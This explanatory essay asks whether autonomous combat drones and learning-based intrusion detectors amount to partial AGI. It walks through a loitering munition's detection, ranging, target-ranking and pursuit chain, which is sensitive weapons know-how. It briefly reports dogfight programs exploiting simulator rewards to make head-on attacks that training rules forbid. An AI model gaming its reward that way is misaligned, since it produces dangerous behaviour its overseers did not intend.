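# Do Autonomous Combat Drones and Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems Count as Partial Artificial General Intelligence?

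## What the question means: general intelligence, autonomy and three senses of "partial"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that performs at about human level or better across a wide range of cognitive tasks, including new ones, though definitions differ in detail. Narrow AI is built for one task or a small family of tasks, however well it performs them. Some combat drones can pick out and strike a target with no pilot at the controls, and some network security tools adjust themselves to the traffic they monitor. People associate acting alone and learning from experience with minds, so it makes sense to ask whether such machines are already a partial form of AGI.

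The clearest case among the drones is the loitering munition, a drone that searches an area for a target and attacks by diving into it or dropping a charge. In *Killing Me Softly*, MacDonald and Howell surveyed more than 250 military drone types in 2019 and counted 32 finished loitering munitions. The lightest weighed about 3 kilograms, and the smaller models could fly for roughly 20 minutes. Nine of the 32 had an "autonomous strike capability", but that count relies on manufacturers' claims, taken from their websites and trade news. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, though official definitions vary.

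An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that monitors network traffic or computer activity and raises an alarm at signs of attack. The simplest kind compares that data with a list of known attacks. A learning-based IDS can instead build a statistical model of normal activity and flag departures from it, a method called anomaly detection. Some of these systems keep updating the model while in use. The alarm usually goes to a human analyst, who decides how to respond.

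Official and policy writers define general AI by its breadth. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), written for US legislators, describes narrow systems as able to do only the specific task they were trained for, and general AI as able to do a broad range of tasks, including some it wasn't trained for. *A Survey of Military AI Technologies* (Madhavan and Sahu, 2024) adds that a narrow system cannot transfer what it has learned to a new domain without a lot of human help. Neither definition mentions whether a system can act on its own.

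### Skill, autonomy, learning and generality

The question tends to conflate four properties. Skill is how well a system performs a task. Autonomy is how far it acts without human involvement once started. Learning is a lasting change in what the system does, caused by data or experience. Generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do or learn to do.

A system can act autonomously without learning or doing anything difficult. A basic thermostat, for example, can control the heating for years without human help, but its task is very easy and it learns nothing. Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018) uses the thermostat to show how loose the usual definitions of AI are. If AI means doing things that normally take human intelligence, such as perceiving and deciding, then a thermostat arguably has it.

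Deep Blue, the IBM chess engine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was highly skilled at chess but could do nothing else. Madhavan and Sahu call it a prime example of an expert system, one that runs on rules human experts worked out in advance. A phone keyboard learns its owner's vocabulary and begins to suggest the names of friends, but the owner chooses whether to use them. A chatbot has breadth, since it can translate a letter, explain a tax form and draft some code, but it does these things only when somebody types a prompt.

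*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates four real systems on separate scales for autonomy and generality, each from 0 to 5.

| System | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chatbot without tools) | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (chatbot with tools) | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo (driverless car) | 4 | 2 |

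The most autonomous machine in the table is a car that can only drive, and the least autonomous is a chatbot that works across several unrelated domains. A pilotless drone has more in common with the car. The grades are the two authors' judgements rather than measurements. The chatbots are old by now, but the pattern does not depend on their age.

The AI researcher François Chollet has a good explanation for why people confuse these properties. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using some general ability that would also help with other tasks. In people, then, skill is decent evidence of general intelligence. The inference fails for machines because developers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or huge amounts of training data. Whatever intelligence a chess program reflects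 belongs to the researchers who wrote it. Similarly, a soldier who spots a camouflaged vehicle has eyesight and judgement that would be useful in many other jobs, while a drone that spots the same vehicle may only be able to spot vehicles.

Chollet's argument assumes that intelligence lies in acquiring skills, but not everyone has shared that view. He cites Marvin Minsky's 1968 definition of AI as the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. Drones and intrusion detectors both qualify as AI under this definition. But a machine can qualify by doing a single task, so qualifying is not evidence that it is general.

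Autonomy can also be defined in terms of learning. Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, as quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), holds that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perceptions and learning. By that standard, a drone with a frozen model (one whose parameters no longer change after deployment) is less autonomous than it appears from having no pilot on board. A detector that keeps relearning is more autonomous than one might assume, given that a human supervises it. Chatham House instead calls a system automated if it follows fixed if-then rules and autonomous if it makes probabilistic guesses about the best action. Under that definition, it judged most military drones of the time to be automated.

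Both usages are legitimate, but they include a claim about how a machine thinks in the meaning of "autonomy", so anyone who adopts either has partly answered the question before examining any drones. The plainer sense, in which autonomy is just the absence of human involvement, leaves the question open.

### Weak and strong autonomy

Engineers usually use "autonomy" in the plainer sense, which Totschnig describes in *Fully autonomous AI* (2019) as the capacity to operate independently of human guidance. He notes that until recently engineers could achieve it only by controlling the conditions around the machine. Assembly-line robots, for example, work reliably because people have prepared everything within their reach. In a longer paper with the same title (2020), he calls this notion oddly weak from a philosopher's point of view, since it takes for granted that the agent's goal is fixed.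 Philosophers usually use the word in a more demanding sense, to mean deciding for oneself what one's goal or principle of action will be.

Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, treats the contrast as two levels of autonomy. Weak autonomy is the ability to choose and carry out actions towards a goal set from outside. Strong autonomy is the ability to set and revise one's own goals and values. A drone that selects its own route, circles until it has a clearer view and then picks one of two vehicles shows weak autonomy. It would show strong autonomy only if it dropped the search for vehicles and took up a purpose of its own.

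Learning alone does not make a system strongly autonomous in Yamada's scheme. The system must also be able to rebuild the standards by which it evaluates its options, which Yamada explicitly says takes more than adjusting parameters. An intrusion detector that updates its model of normal traffic every hour is adjusting parameters, but it still detects unusual traffic because its makers fixed that purpose.

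Even the word "goal" overstates what these systems have. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a computer scientist's commentary on Totschnig, discusses the gap between a goal in the ordinary, abstract sense and the fixed measurable quantity that often stands in for one in AI systems. In intrusion detection, the network's owner wants to keep intruders out, while the software computes a score for how unusual some traffic looks.

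Neither strong nor weak autonomy settles whether a machine is general. The definitions of general AI from the Congressional Research Service and from Madhavan and Sahu do not require self-chosen goals, and a system could in principle do almost any intellectual work on request without choosing a goal. Drones' lack of strong autonomy therefore does not by itself rule them out. Their weak autonomy does little to support their case, since a machine can have plenty of it within a single task.

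### New data and new tasks

The word "adapt" causes similar confusion. Suppose a drone's software learned to recognise armoured vehicles from summer photographs and must now recognise them in winter. The task is the same, but the data differ from the training data. This is called distribution shift. It also affects an intrusion detector when a company's staff start working from home and the pattern of logins suddenly changes.

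Task transfer means using what was learned on one task to do a different one. The drone would show it if it used what it had learned about vehicles to judge whether a bridge could carry them, and the detector would if it used what it had learned about network traffic to spot forged invoices.

Chollet's scale of generalisation helps to place the two. Local generalisation, at the lower end, is the ability to handle new examples of a familiar kind, as when an image classifier sorts unseen photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the designers could not have foreseen, such as a household robot making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Extreme generalisation reaches entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 Chollet found it only in humans and perhaps some other animals. Distribution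 shift begins roughly where local generalisation stops, because the data no longer come from the distribution the system learned from. Chatham House warned that a learning system may miss an event that differs only slightly from those it has encountered, so coping with distribution shift is an achievement, but a system that does so is still performing the same task.

Who does the adapting also matters. If a manufacturer collects pictures of patrol boats and retrains the drone on them, the drone will find patrol boats, but the engineers will have done the adapting. Chollet similarly distinguishes situations new only to the system from those also new to its developer, since a developer who foresaw a problem may have built in the solution. Madhavan and Sahu's definition of narrow AI includes the same proviso about human help.

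### Three senses of "partial"

"Partial AGI" has no agreed meaning. It could mean a low degree of general intelligence, in the way that someone after two years of lessons has partial French. A drone would need some breadth to qualify, even if the breadth were small and the performance poor. This sense also presupposes that generality comes in degrees, because no system could have a little generality if there were only two classes, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that generality does come in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI agents, reports that they criticize an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues for sorting systems into only those two classes.

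"Partial AGI" could also mean a component of AGI, as a lens is part of a camera although it takes no photographs by itself. On this reading, a drone's ability to recognise objects is partial AGI because any general intelligence would need that ability. This sense may be too broad. Yamada lists perception, memory, describing a situation and physical movement as the core functions of a human-like artificial agent, and a security camera on a motorised mount arguably has most of them.

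"Partial" could also mean a forerunner, as gliders were forerunners of the airliner. This is a historical claim, and supporting it would require showing that something, such as techniques or data, passed from drones and detectors into later systems that turned out to be general. It could be true even of a machine with no general ability.

Arguments for the label can switch between senses of "partial". For example, someone might correctly observe that a drone has image recognition, which a general intelligence would also need, and conclude that the drone has a small degree of general intelligence. That conclusion needs a further argument to show that having one component of general intelligence means having some degree of it.

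### How defence writers classify military AI

Defence writers mostly classify current military AI as narrow and treat AGI as a future possibility. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) classified all AI systems of its day as narrow and reported general agreement among experts that general AI was many decades away. In its 2024 primer, the Service lists autonomous vehicles and cyber operations among the military uses of narrow AI, and says that general AI does not yet exist and may never do so. MacDonald and Howell, who write about drones, say explicitly that they have in mind the extensive use of narrow AI, not the creation of general AI.

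American law makes the same division. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence act, the U.S. Congress told the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee on AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that approach or achieve AGI. That wording puts AGI beyond anything the military had at the time, including drones. The section does not define AGI. The Washington Times (2024) had already reported a similar complaint from a Colonel Faber, who said that researchers work on narrower tasks such as image recognition because nobody has adequately defined the "general purpose thinking machine".

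These classifications deserve some weight, but they describe how the writers use the terms, and none reports a test of a drone or a detector. Some are also dated. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to exceed human cognitive ability within a decade, far sooner than "many decades". When Madhavan and Sahu wrote in late 2024 that all current and mature AI was narrow, chatbots could already work across several domains, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades reflect. The claim about all AI is therefore open to dispute, but the classification of a drone built only to find and strike targets does not depend on it.

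In *Are Autonomous Weapons also Intelligent?*, written while he was a NATO assistant secretary general, Missiroli calls autonomy a relative concept and says that, with very few exceptions, current weapon systems are semi-autonomous at best.

No named author seems to have defended at length the claim that combat drones or intrusion detectors are partial AGI. The closest is a passing remark by someone who shared Singer's *War Machines*, a magazine article on battlefield robots, with a mailing list. The poster thought the technology "the closest to real AGI there is" and expected advances to come soonest there. That sounds more like the forerunner sense of "partial" than a claim about what the robots could do.

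Any defence of the label "partial AGI" has to rest on definitions that treat intelligence as a matter of degree. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, a system that has mastered one task but can transfer nothing even to closely related ones scores 1 for generality, not 0. A defender could call that a small amount of general intelligence, though mastery of a single task is what most people mean by narrow intelligence.

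## How a combat drone finds and attacks a target without a pilot

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snow-covered test range in Sweden, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive on it. The drone was part of the Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition programme (ALMA) at BAE Systems Bofors, the British arms company's Swedish subsidiary. A startup called Scaleout Systems supplied the onboard AI. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the drone searched for about 200 seconds and completed the mission in under 320.

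People made several of the decisions before take-off. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, they drew the map, set the mission's parameters and pressed a button to start the mission. A pilot stood by but never took over.

There is little public evidence about this flight, and TechRadar notes that BAE's own release on the event does not mention the strike. The software did not need the data link, but the drone kept it throughout, so the flight did not test what happens when the link fails and no pilot can step in. One successful mission is also very little evidence of how often such a drone would succeed.

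The most detailed technical description is *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by Scaleout, the company that wrote the software. It describes an "arctic strike demonstration" at Karlskoga in Sweden, at -18 °C and in heavy fog. The drone carried a YOLOv8 Nano object detector on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano computer. This may not have been the same flight, and Tom's Hardware calls it a separate test. The place and season match, since BAE held its three-day Winter Demo 2026 at Karlskoga, and Scaleout's home page, *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, presents its Arctic drone work and an "ALMA Demo" together under the Winter Demo's name. But the technical account lists only three types of target (a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle) and mentions neither an armoured engineering vehicle nor a dropped explosive.

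The most likely explanation is one event with more than one flight, or more than one version of the drone. The figures below for hardware, frame rate and speed come from Scaleout's technical account, while the mission time and the details of the strike come from reports on ALMA. The software chain is probably much the same in both.

### From a camera frame to a named object

The process starts with a camera that delivers about 30 frames a second. The drone flies at roughly 20 metres a second, so it moves about 67 centimetres between frames. Each frame goes to an object detector, a program that finds objects in the image and assigns each one to a class, such as "radar vehicle".

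YOLO stands for "you only look once", because the network processes the whole picture in a single pass instead of examining one region after another. Nano is the smallest model in the YOLOv8 family. Its publisher, Ultralytics, lists the standard version at 3.2 million parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. At two bytes each, they would take up 6.4 megabytes, about as much as a couple of phone photographs. The standard version recognises 80 classes of everyday objects, and a version retrained on a few types of military vehicle would be slightly smaller. Tom's Hardware points out that hobbyists can buy the board that runs it.

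To train a detector, people collect pictures, draw a box around every vehicle and label it. Training then adjusts the parameters until the network's boxes and labels match the human ones. In flight, the software shrinks each frame to a fixed size, commonly 640 by 640 pixels, and passes it through the network's layers. The early layers respond to edges and textures, the later ones to larger shapes. At that size, YOLOv8 produces 8,400 candidate boxes, each with a score for every class on its list. The software discards the low-scoring boxes and, where several boxes cover the same object, keeps the best one. The result might be a single box 30 pixels high, labeled as a radar vehicle with a confidence of 0.86.

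A confidence score of 0.86 doesn't mean that the detector is right 86% of the time, even though scores run from 0 to 1 like probabilities. Developers can check how well scores match the real success rate on test pictures, but the match may not hold for other kinds of pictures. The detector is also limited to the classes it was trained on. If it was trained on three types of vehicle, it must either label a fourth type as one of those three or treat it as background.

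All this has to happen quickly, because a calculated position becomes less accurate as the drone moves. Scaleout set a limit of 30 milliseconds and reports that the drone took about that long in the field. A drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 60 centimetres in that time.

### Working out how far away it is

A box in a picture gives the direction of an object but not its distance. Some drones measure distance with a laser or a second camera. Scaleout's drone calculates it from the size of the object in the picture, using the pinhole camera model.

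The model treats the lens as a tiny hole. Rays of light from the top and bottom of a vehicle cross at the hole and form two triangles of the same shape, a large one outside the camera and a small one inside. The vehicle's real height therefore has the same ratio to its distance as its height in the picture has to the focal length of the camera. Rearranged, this gives:

distance = f × H / h

Here f is the focal length in pixels, H is the real height in metres and h is the height in the picture in pixels. Suppose that the focal length is 1,000 pixels and that a vehicle 3 metres tall appears 30 pixels high. The distance is 1,000 × 3 / 30 = 100 metres. (These values are only an illustration, since Scaleout names the model without publishing its settings.)

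The distance estimate is accurate only if the detector draws its boxes tightly. If the box is one pixel too short, the estimate becomes 103 metres instead of 100. At 200 metres the same vehicle would be only 15 pixels high, and the same error would move the estimate to 214 metres. Scaleout reports errors of 0.5% to 5% for single frames, which would be 0.5 to 5 metres at 100 metres.

A bigger problem is that the software looks up H according to the class that the detector reported, rather than measuring it from the picture. If the detector mistakes the 3-metre-tall vehicle for a type that is 2 metres tall, the calculation gives 1,000 × 2 / 30 = 67 metres, and the drone places the vehicle 33 metres closer than it really is.

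The drone's formula can't calculate the range of an object of unknown size, because an object 30 pixels tall in the image could be a vehicle 3 metres tall at 100 metres, a building 6 metres tall at 200 metres, or a 30-centimetre toy at 10 metres. A person who had never seen the vehicle could still make a decent guess from nearby trees, the width of the road or the soldiers standing next to it, but the formula uses none of these clues.

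Next, the software combines the distance with the direction of the camera and the position of the drone to obtain a point on the map. Single estimates jump around, because GPS drifts and the boxes change slightly from frame to frame. The drone needs to track the object, which means linking detections in successive frames to one physical thing. Scaleout then takes a running average of the positions, in which detections with higher confidence count for more:

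estimate = (c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + ... + cₙxₙ) / (c₁ + c₂ + ... + cₙ)

Each x is a position estimate and each c is the confidence in that estimate. Suppose the drone measures distances of 98, 103 and 110 metres to a vehicle, all corrected for its own movement, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. A plain average would be 103.7 metres, but the weighted average is 101.8 because the third reading's low confidence gives it less influence. Scaleout also uses a "gating mechanism", which in trackers usually means rejecting any reading too far from the current estimate. It reports final positions within 1 to 2 metres of the true position.

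Averaging removes much of the error that varies from frame to frame, but it can't correct a wrong class. If a vehicle 3 metres tall is misclassified and every frame uses a height of 2 metres, every distance estimate will be a third too short, and so will the average.

### Choosing, chasing and releasing

When the drone has located several objects, it ranks them. Scaleout uses a weighted scoring formula with criteria that people can change for each mission. It does not publish the formula, but as an invented example, suppose 60% of the score depends on the value planners assigned to the vehicle's type, 30% on the detector's confidence, and 10% on how often the drone has detected the vehicle, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

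| Object | Value of type | Confidence | Sightings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering vehicle | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| Truck | 0.4 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.63 |

The drone would attack the engineering vehicle, even though the detector gives the truck a higher confidence score. If the planners swapped the two type values, the truck would score 0.99 and the engineering vehicle 0.50, and the drone would attack the truck. The formula includes the value the planners gave the engineering vehicle but not their reasons for it, such as its ability to clear a path through a minefield.

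The drone still chooses its target in flight, without anyone's approval. The software keeps recalculating the list, so a newly detected vehicle with a higher score can replace the current target. TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* reports that the ALMA drone chose the most valuable target. A target's value here is the one set for the mission.

The drone often loses sight of its target, such as when the target moves behind trees or the drone turns sharply. The software therefore stores the chosen target's last confirmed position, with the time and confidence of the detection. If the drone loses the target, it flies to that position and keeps scanning. Once the detector finds the target again with enough confidence, the drone switches to live pursuit.

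For the pursuit, Scaleout uses a PID controller, a standard piece of control engineering that also keeps ovens at the right temperature and cars at a set speed. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms in its formula:

correction = Kₚ·e + Kᵢ·∫e dt + K_d·(de/dt)

The error, e, could be how far the target lies from the centre of the picture. The first term turns the drone harder when the error is larger. The second builds up when an error persists, as in a steady crosswind. The third responds to how fast the error is changing, which stops the drone from swinging past the target. Engineers choose the three constants. The loop runs about 30 to 50 times a second, fast enough to follow a moving vehicle.

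A live pursuit depends mainly on direction, so a range error does less harm than when the drone flies to a remembered position. Range matters more if the drone drops its weapon while moving. Ignoring air resistance, an object takes about 3.2 seconds to fall 50 metres, and at 20 metres a second it travels 64 metres forward in that time. The drone would have to release the weapon 64 metres short of the target, and a range error of 33 metres would ruin the drop. A drone that can hover directly above its target avoids most of this problem.

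Scaleout's account ends with the pursuit, before any weapon is released. The software needs a rule for when to release one, which might require that the confidence is high enough, the target is inside the permitted area and the drone is in the right place. Who sets these limits and what the law requires of them are separate questions from how the software applies them.

The detector is the only trained model in this chain. Engineers wrote the rest, which consists of geometry, averaging, a weighted sum and a control formula. Scaleout makes a similar point in its own favour: "Autonomy, in practice, is not a model. It is a system." That reasonably describes good engineering, but it weakens the argument from autonomy to general intelligence. The drone can complete a mission alone because people broke the mission into small calculations and connected them in advance.

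### Harpy, which chooses targets without learning

A drone needs much less than this to select its own targets. Armies have had Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition, since the 1990s. According to TechRadar, it can detect and attack radar emitters whose locations were unknown at launch.

Harpy finds air-defence radars by detecting the signals they must transmit to work. A seeker of this type measures properties of the radar's pulses, such as their frequency and timing, and compares them with stored descriptions of enemy radars. If they match, the drone steers towards the source and dives into it. Because it homes on a signal, it needs no camera or measurement of the target's distance or size. As far as is publicly known, Harpy uses no learned model.

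Harpy has no neural network, but it fits the definition of an autonomous weapon system better than many newer drones that do. Its operators choose the area and the kinds of radar to attack, but not the particular radar that it hits. If choosing a target were by itself a sign of partial AGI, armies would have had partial AGI some thirty years ago, because Harpy chose targets then by comparing radio pulses with a list. Few people who use the term AGI would want to accept that conclusion.

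### Fighter pilots trained by reward

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has tried nearly the reverse of the Swedish design, with programs that learned to fly and fight but did not have to recognise anything in a picture. In its AlphaDogfight Trials, which ended in August 2020, eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another at close range, using only guns. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0 in the simulator.

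Several of the teams used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its parameters to make the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. After a very large number of fights, it may find tactics that nobody programmed. This is much more substantial learning than matching labels to pictures of trucks, and it makes these programs stronger candidates for some degree of general intelligence than the Swedish drone.

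The reward takes careful design, however. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (Pope and colleagues, 2021) describes the Lockheed Martin entry, which came second. In the simulated fights, an aircraft did damage when it kept its opponent inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. An untrained program almost never manages this by luck, so rewarding damage alone would give it very little to learn from. The team therefore used expert knowledge to add rewards for intermediate steps, such as getting into a good position behind the opponent. They trained separate programs for manoeuvring, aggressive shooting and cautious shooting, and then another to switch between them.

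The 5–0 result also depended on the simulator. The programs received exact information about the opponent's position and movement, which a human pilot has to work out by sight and from instruments. They also made head-on gun attacks, which US training rules forbid because of the collision risk. The programs flew this way because a simulated crash meant losing only a few points.

DARPA and the US Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly. Programs trained by machine learning first flew it in December 2022, and DARPA reported some differences from the simulation results. In September 2023 the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots were aboard the X-62A but did not have to take over during the dogfights. The Air Force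 did not disclose who won.

Over 21 test flights, the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, so engineers did at least some of the work of adapting the programs from simulation to real flight. The programs learned one family of manoeuvres in one type of aircraft. Their training did not teach them to find a truck in a photograph, and the 3.2-million-parameter detector that can do this cannot fly an aircraft.

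### What onboard guidance adds in Ukraine

The current interest in drones that can operate without a radio link comes mainly from the war in Ukraine, where Russian jammers disrupt communications. Fortune (2025) reports that jammed drones veer off course or fall from the sky. Many attack drones now have limited autonomy to deal with this. A pilot finds the target and marks it in the video, and the onboard software keeps following the target if the link fails near the end of the flight.

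Auterion makes a guidance computer of this kind called Skynode S. The Decoder reports that Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, said drones with the device hit their targets 100% of the time in their first uses in Ukraine, compared with 20 to 40% for manually flown drones that lost the connection to their pilot. Meier sells the product, and he did not expect the rate to stay that high.

A perfect record can also be weak evidence if it is short. If a drone hit five targets in five attempts, its true hit rate could still be as low as about 55% (at that rate, five hits in a row would happen 5% of the time). For ten hits in ten attempts, it could be as low as about 74%. The comparison group contains only drones that lost their link, so the figures measure how much guidance helps under jamming. The average benefit over all flights would be smaller.

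Kateryna Bondar (2025), a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gave a less extreme estimate in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. She put the success rate at 10 to 20% without autonomous navigation and at around 70 to 80% with it. On average, that would cut the number of drones needed per hit from between five and ten to fewer than two. Her estimate doesn't come from a controlled trial either, and armies have good reasons not to publish one. Still, both estimates suggest that autonomous navigation raises the success rate. A drone that can follow a marked vehicle has some chance of hitting it after the video cuts out, while one that depends on its pilot has very little.

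Shield AI, an American company, says that its V-BAT surveillance drone flew more than 35 missions in Ukraine in 2025 and identified more than 200 Russian targets, according to Fortune. These figures show that the drone can operate under jamming, but they don't measure its accuracy, because they leave out how many objects it missed or misidentified. They also don't include how much of the identifying its operators did.

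People still find and choose most targets. Maila's *Ukranian Drones*, a repost of a press feature, reports that drones under full human control remain far more common than new ones that can chase a target after locking on to it. In the attack that opens the feature, a surveillance drone had spotted signs that a Russian drone team had moved into some abandoned warehouses, and a Ukrainian pilot and his navigator set out to kill the team or drive it off. Somebody had to work out from indirect signs who was using the buildings, which a vehicle detector is not trained to do.

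Some units automate more than the final approach. *Drone Swarms Go to War* describes small groups of armed Ukrainian drones that use software from a startup called Swarmer to coordinate, without a pilot, which drone attacks first and when. This relieves operators of work that would be very hard to do by radio, but choosing the order and timing of attacks is still part of the same task of attacking a target.

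### When the pictures change

The detector is also the part of the chain most exposed to distribution shift. Scaleout says that Arctic conditions, camouflage and new types of target degrade its models over time, and that fog made detection harder in the Swedish test. It does not report how many vehicles the detector missed. Its chief executive, Andreas Hellander, told TecnoAndroid that a model trained in a desert will not work well in a city. He also warned, in Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025), that systems without updates may lose their relevance when people need them most. Hellander has an interest in stressing the problem because Scaleout sells a network for retraining models on data from the field, but independent tests support him.

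*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis et al., 2019) tested standard object detectors on pictures with artificial snow, fog, frost, blur and other damage. Performance dropped to between 30 and 60% of its original level. Training the detectors on pictures with altered textures recovered a good part of the loss. The test pictures were mostly ordinary photographs and street scenes, so the percentages are not failure rates for a military drone.

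Disguise and unusual movement can also fool a detector. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, describes a DARPA test of a ground system for detecting people. Engineers spent six days training it on Marines walking around. Eight Marines then tried to approach it undetected. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight, though a human guard would presumably have noticed the box, since the Marines under it were giggling. The test was small and did not involve a drone, but it shows that a detector can learn to recognize walking people without learning what a person is.

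Decoys also fool people. The Washington Post reported in 2022 that Ukraine had built wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers, and that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at the copies after its drones spotted them. Those drones sent their pictures to human operators, so onboard recognition was not at fault. But an onboard detector that had learned to recognise launchers by their shape would probably give a good copy a high score from the same pictures.

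If the detector mislabels a new type of vehicle, the error carries through every later step. Suppose a drone's detector has been trained to recognise only missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles, and a civilian crane lorry drives into view. If the detector labels the lorry a launcher, the range formula will use a launcher's height and the ranking formula will add a launcher's value. The tracker will then average positions that are consistent but wrong. Each later step would be working as designed, but none would check whether the object was a launcher.

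A high confidence score offers little protection against this. In 2021 Defense One reported on an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program that had been trained on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. On data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right only about 25% of the time. Major General Daniel Simpson said it had nevertheless estimated that it was right 90% of the time. A release rule that required a confidence of 0.8 would have let most of those mistakes through.

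## How a learning-based intrusion detection system recognises an attack

An intrusion detector works a little like the drone's target recognition, in that it turns measurements into a score and compares the score with a limit. It starts with packets, the small blocks of data that computers exchange, or with log entries, such as records of who signed in and when. Software converts these into features, numbers that summarise the activity. A model then scores the features, and a score above the limit sets off an alarm.

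A single packet rarely shows whether an attack is under way. A request to open a connection may come from a customer visiting a website, or it may be one of millions sent to overwhelm the server. *Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to explain why its detector, also called Kitsune, describes each packet by the recent traffic around it. The detector calculates 23 statistics, such as the average packet size and the number of packets sent, over each of five periods reaching from a tenth of a second to a minute into the past, which gives 115 features for every packet.

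Kitsune is meant to run on cheap routers, which lack the memory to store all those packets, so it keeps running totals that fade with time. Before it adds a new packet, it multiplies the old totals by 2^(−λt), where t is the number of seconds since the last packet and λ sets how fast the totals fade. If λ is 1 and the totals are 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, the average is 500 bytes per packet. When a 1,500-byte packet arrives one second after the last one, Kitsune halves the old totals to 5 packets and 2,500 bytes, then adds the new packet to get 6 packets and 4,000 bytes. The average rises to 667 bytes. Without fading it would have been 591, so fading makes the average respond faster to current traffic.

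Kitsune's engineers chose in advance to measure packet sizes, counts and delays. These features don't capture what a message means, so Kitsune can't distinguish a forged invoice from a genuine one if both produce the same pattern of packets.

### Rules, labelled attacks and normal traffic

Signature-based detectors check activity against a list of known attacks and require no learning. Mirsky and colleagues used one such program, the free Suricata, as a baseline with 13,465 rules. Signatures produce relatively few false alarms, and an analyst can usually see from a match which attack to look for. But these detectors can recognise an attack only if someone has already written a suitable rule.

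*ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) describes a recent test of this weakness. The experimenters replayed traffic captured in 2011 from Neris, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), to Suricata with the current public rules. They attribute the difference in results between Suricata and their own learned detector to the lack of matching rules. Matching rules may have existed earlier, since maintainers retire old ones, so the experimenters looked for the August 2011 ruleset.

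A supervised classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as normal or as particular kinds of attack. It resembles the drone's object detector, but its inputs are features instead of pixels. Because it learns a statistical pattern instead of an exact description, it can catch variations on an attack that a rule would miss. But like the object detector, it can only recognise the classes it was trained on, so it may label an entirely new attack "normal". Labelling is also slow and expensive, because an hour of traffic can contain millions of packets.

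An anomaly detector needs no examples of attacks, so it may catch new ones. It can also catch a thief who signs in with a stolen password, if the thief behaves differently from the account's owner. However, Axelsson (2000) warns in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that an attacker may be able to train such a system to treat his activities as normal. Organisations can run several types of detector together, and Mirsky and colleagues recommend running a signature-based program alongside their own.

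### Rebuilding traffic with an autoencoder

Kitsune is an anomaly detector made of autoencoders. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. Because the compression stops it from simply copying the input, it must use regularities in normal traffic to rebuild that traffic well. It usually does poorly on traffic that breaks those regularities.

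Call the list of features x and the rebuilt version x̂. The score is the squared distance between the two:

s(x) = ||x − x̂||² = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + ... + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²

The detector raises an alarm if s(x) is above a threshold. An invented example uses only two features, the numbers of packets and bytes that a security camera sends each second, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. In normal video the two rise and fall together. Suppose the autoencoder has learned to compress them into their average and rebuild both from it, and that the threshold is 0.01.

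| Traffic | x | Compressed | x̂ | s(x) | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video | (0.60, 0.62) | 0.61 | (0.61, 0.61) | 0.0002 | No |
| Hijacked camera sends a flood of tiny packets | (0.90, 0.10) | 0.50 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.32 | Yes |
| Technician runs a harmless diagnostic test | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.50 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.18 | Yes |
| Intruder makes the camera send a second copy of its video | (0.90, 0.90) | 0.90 | (0.90, 0.90) | 0 | No |

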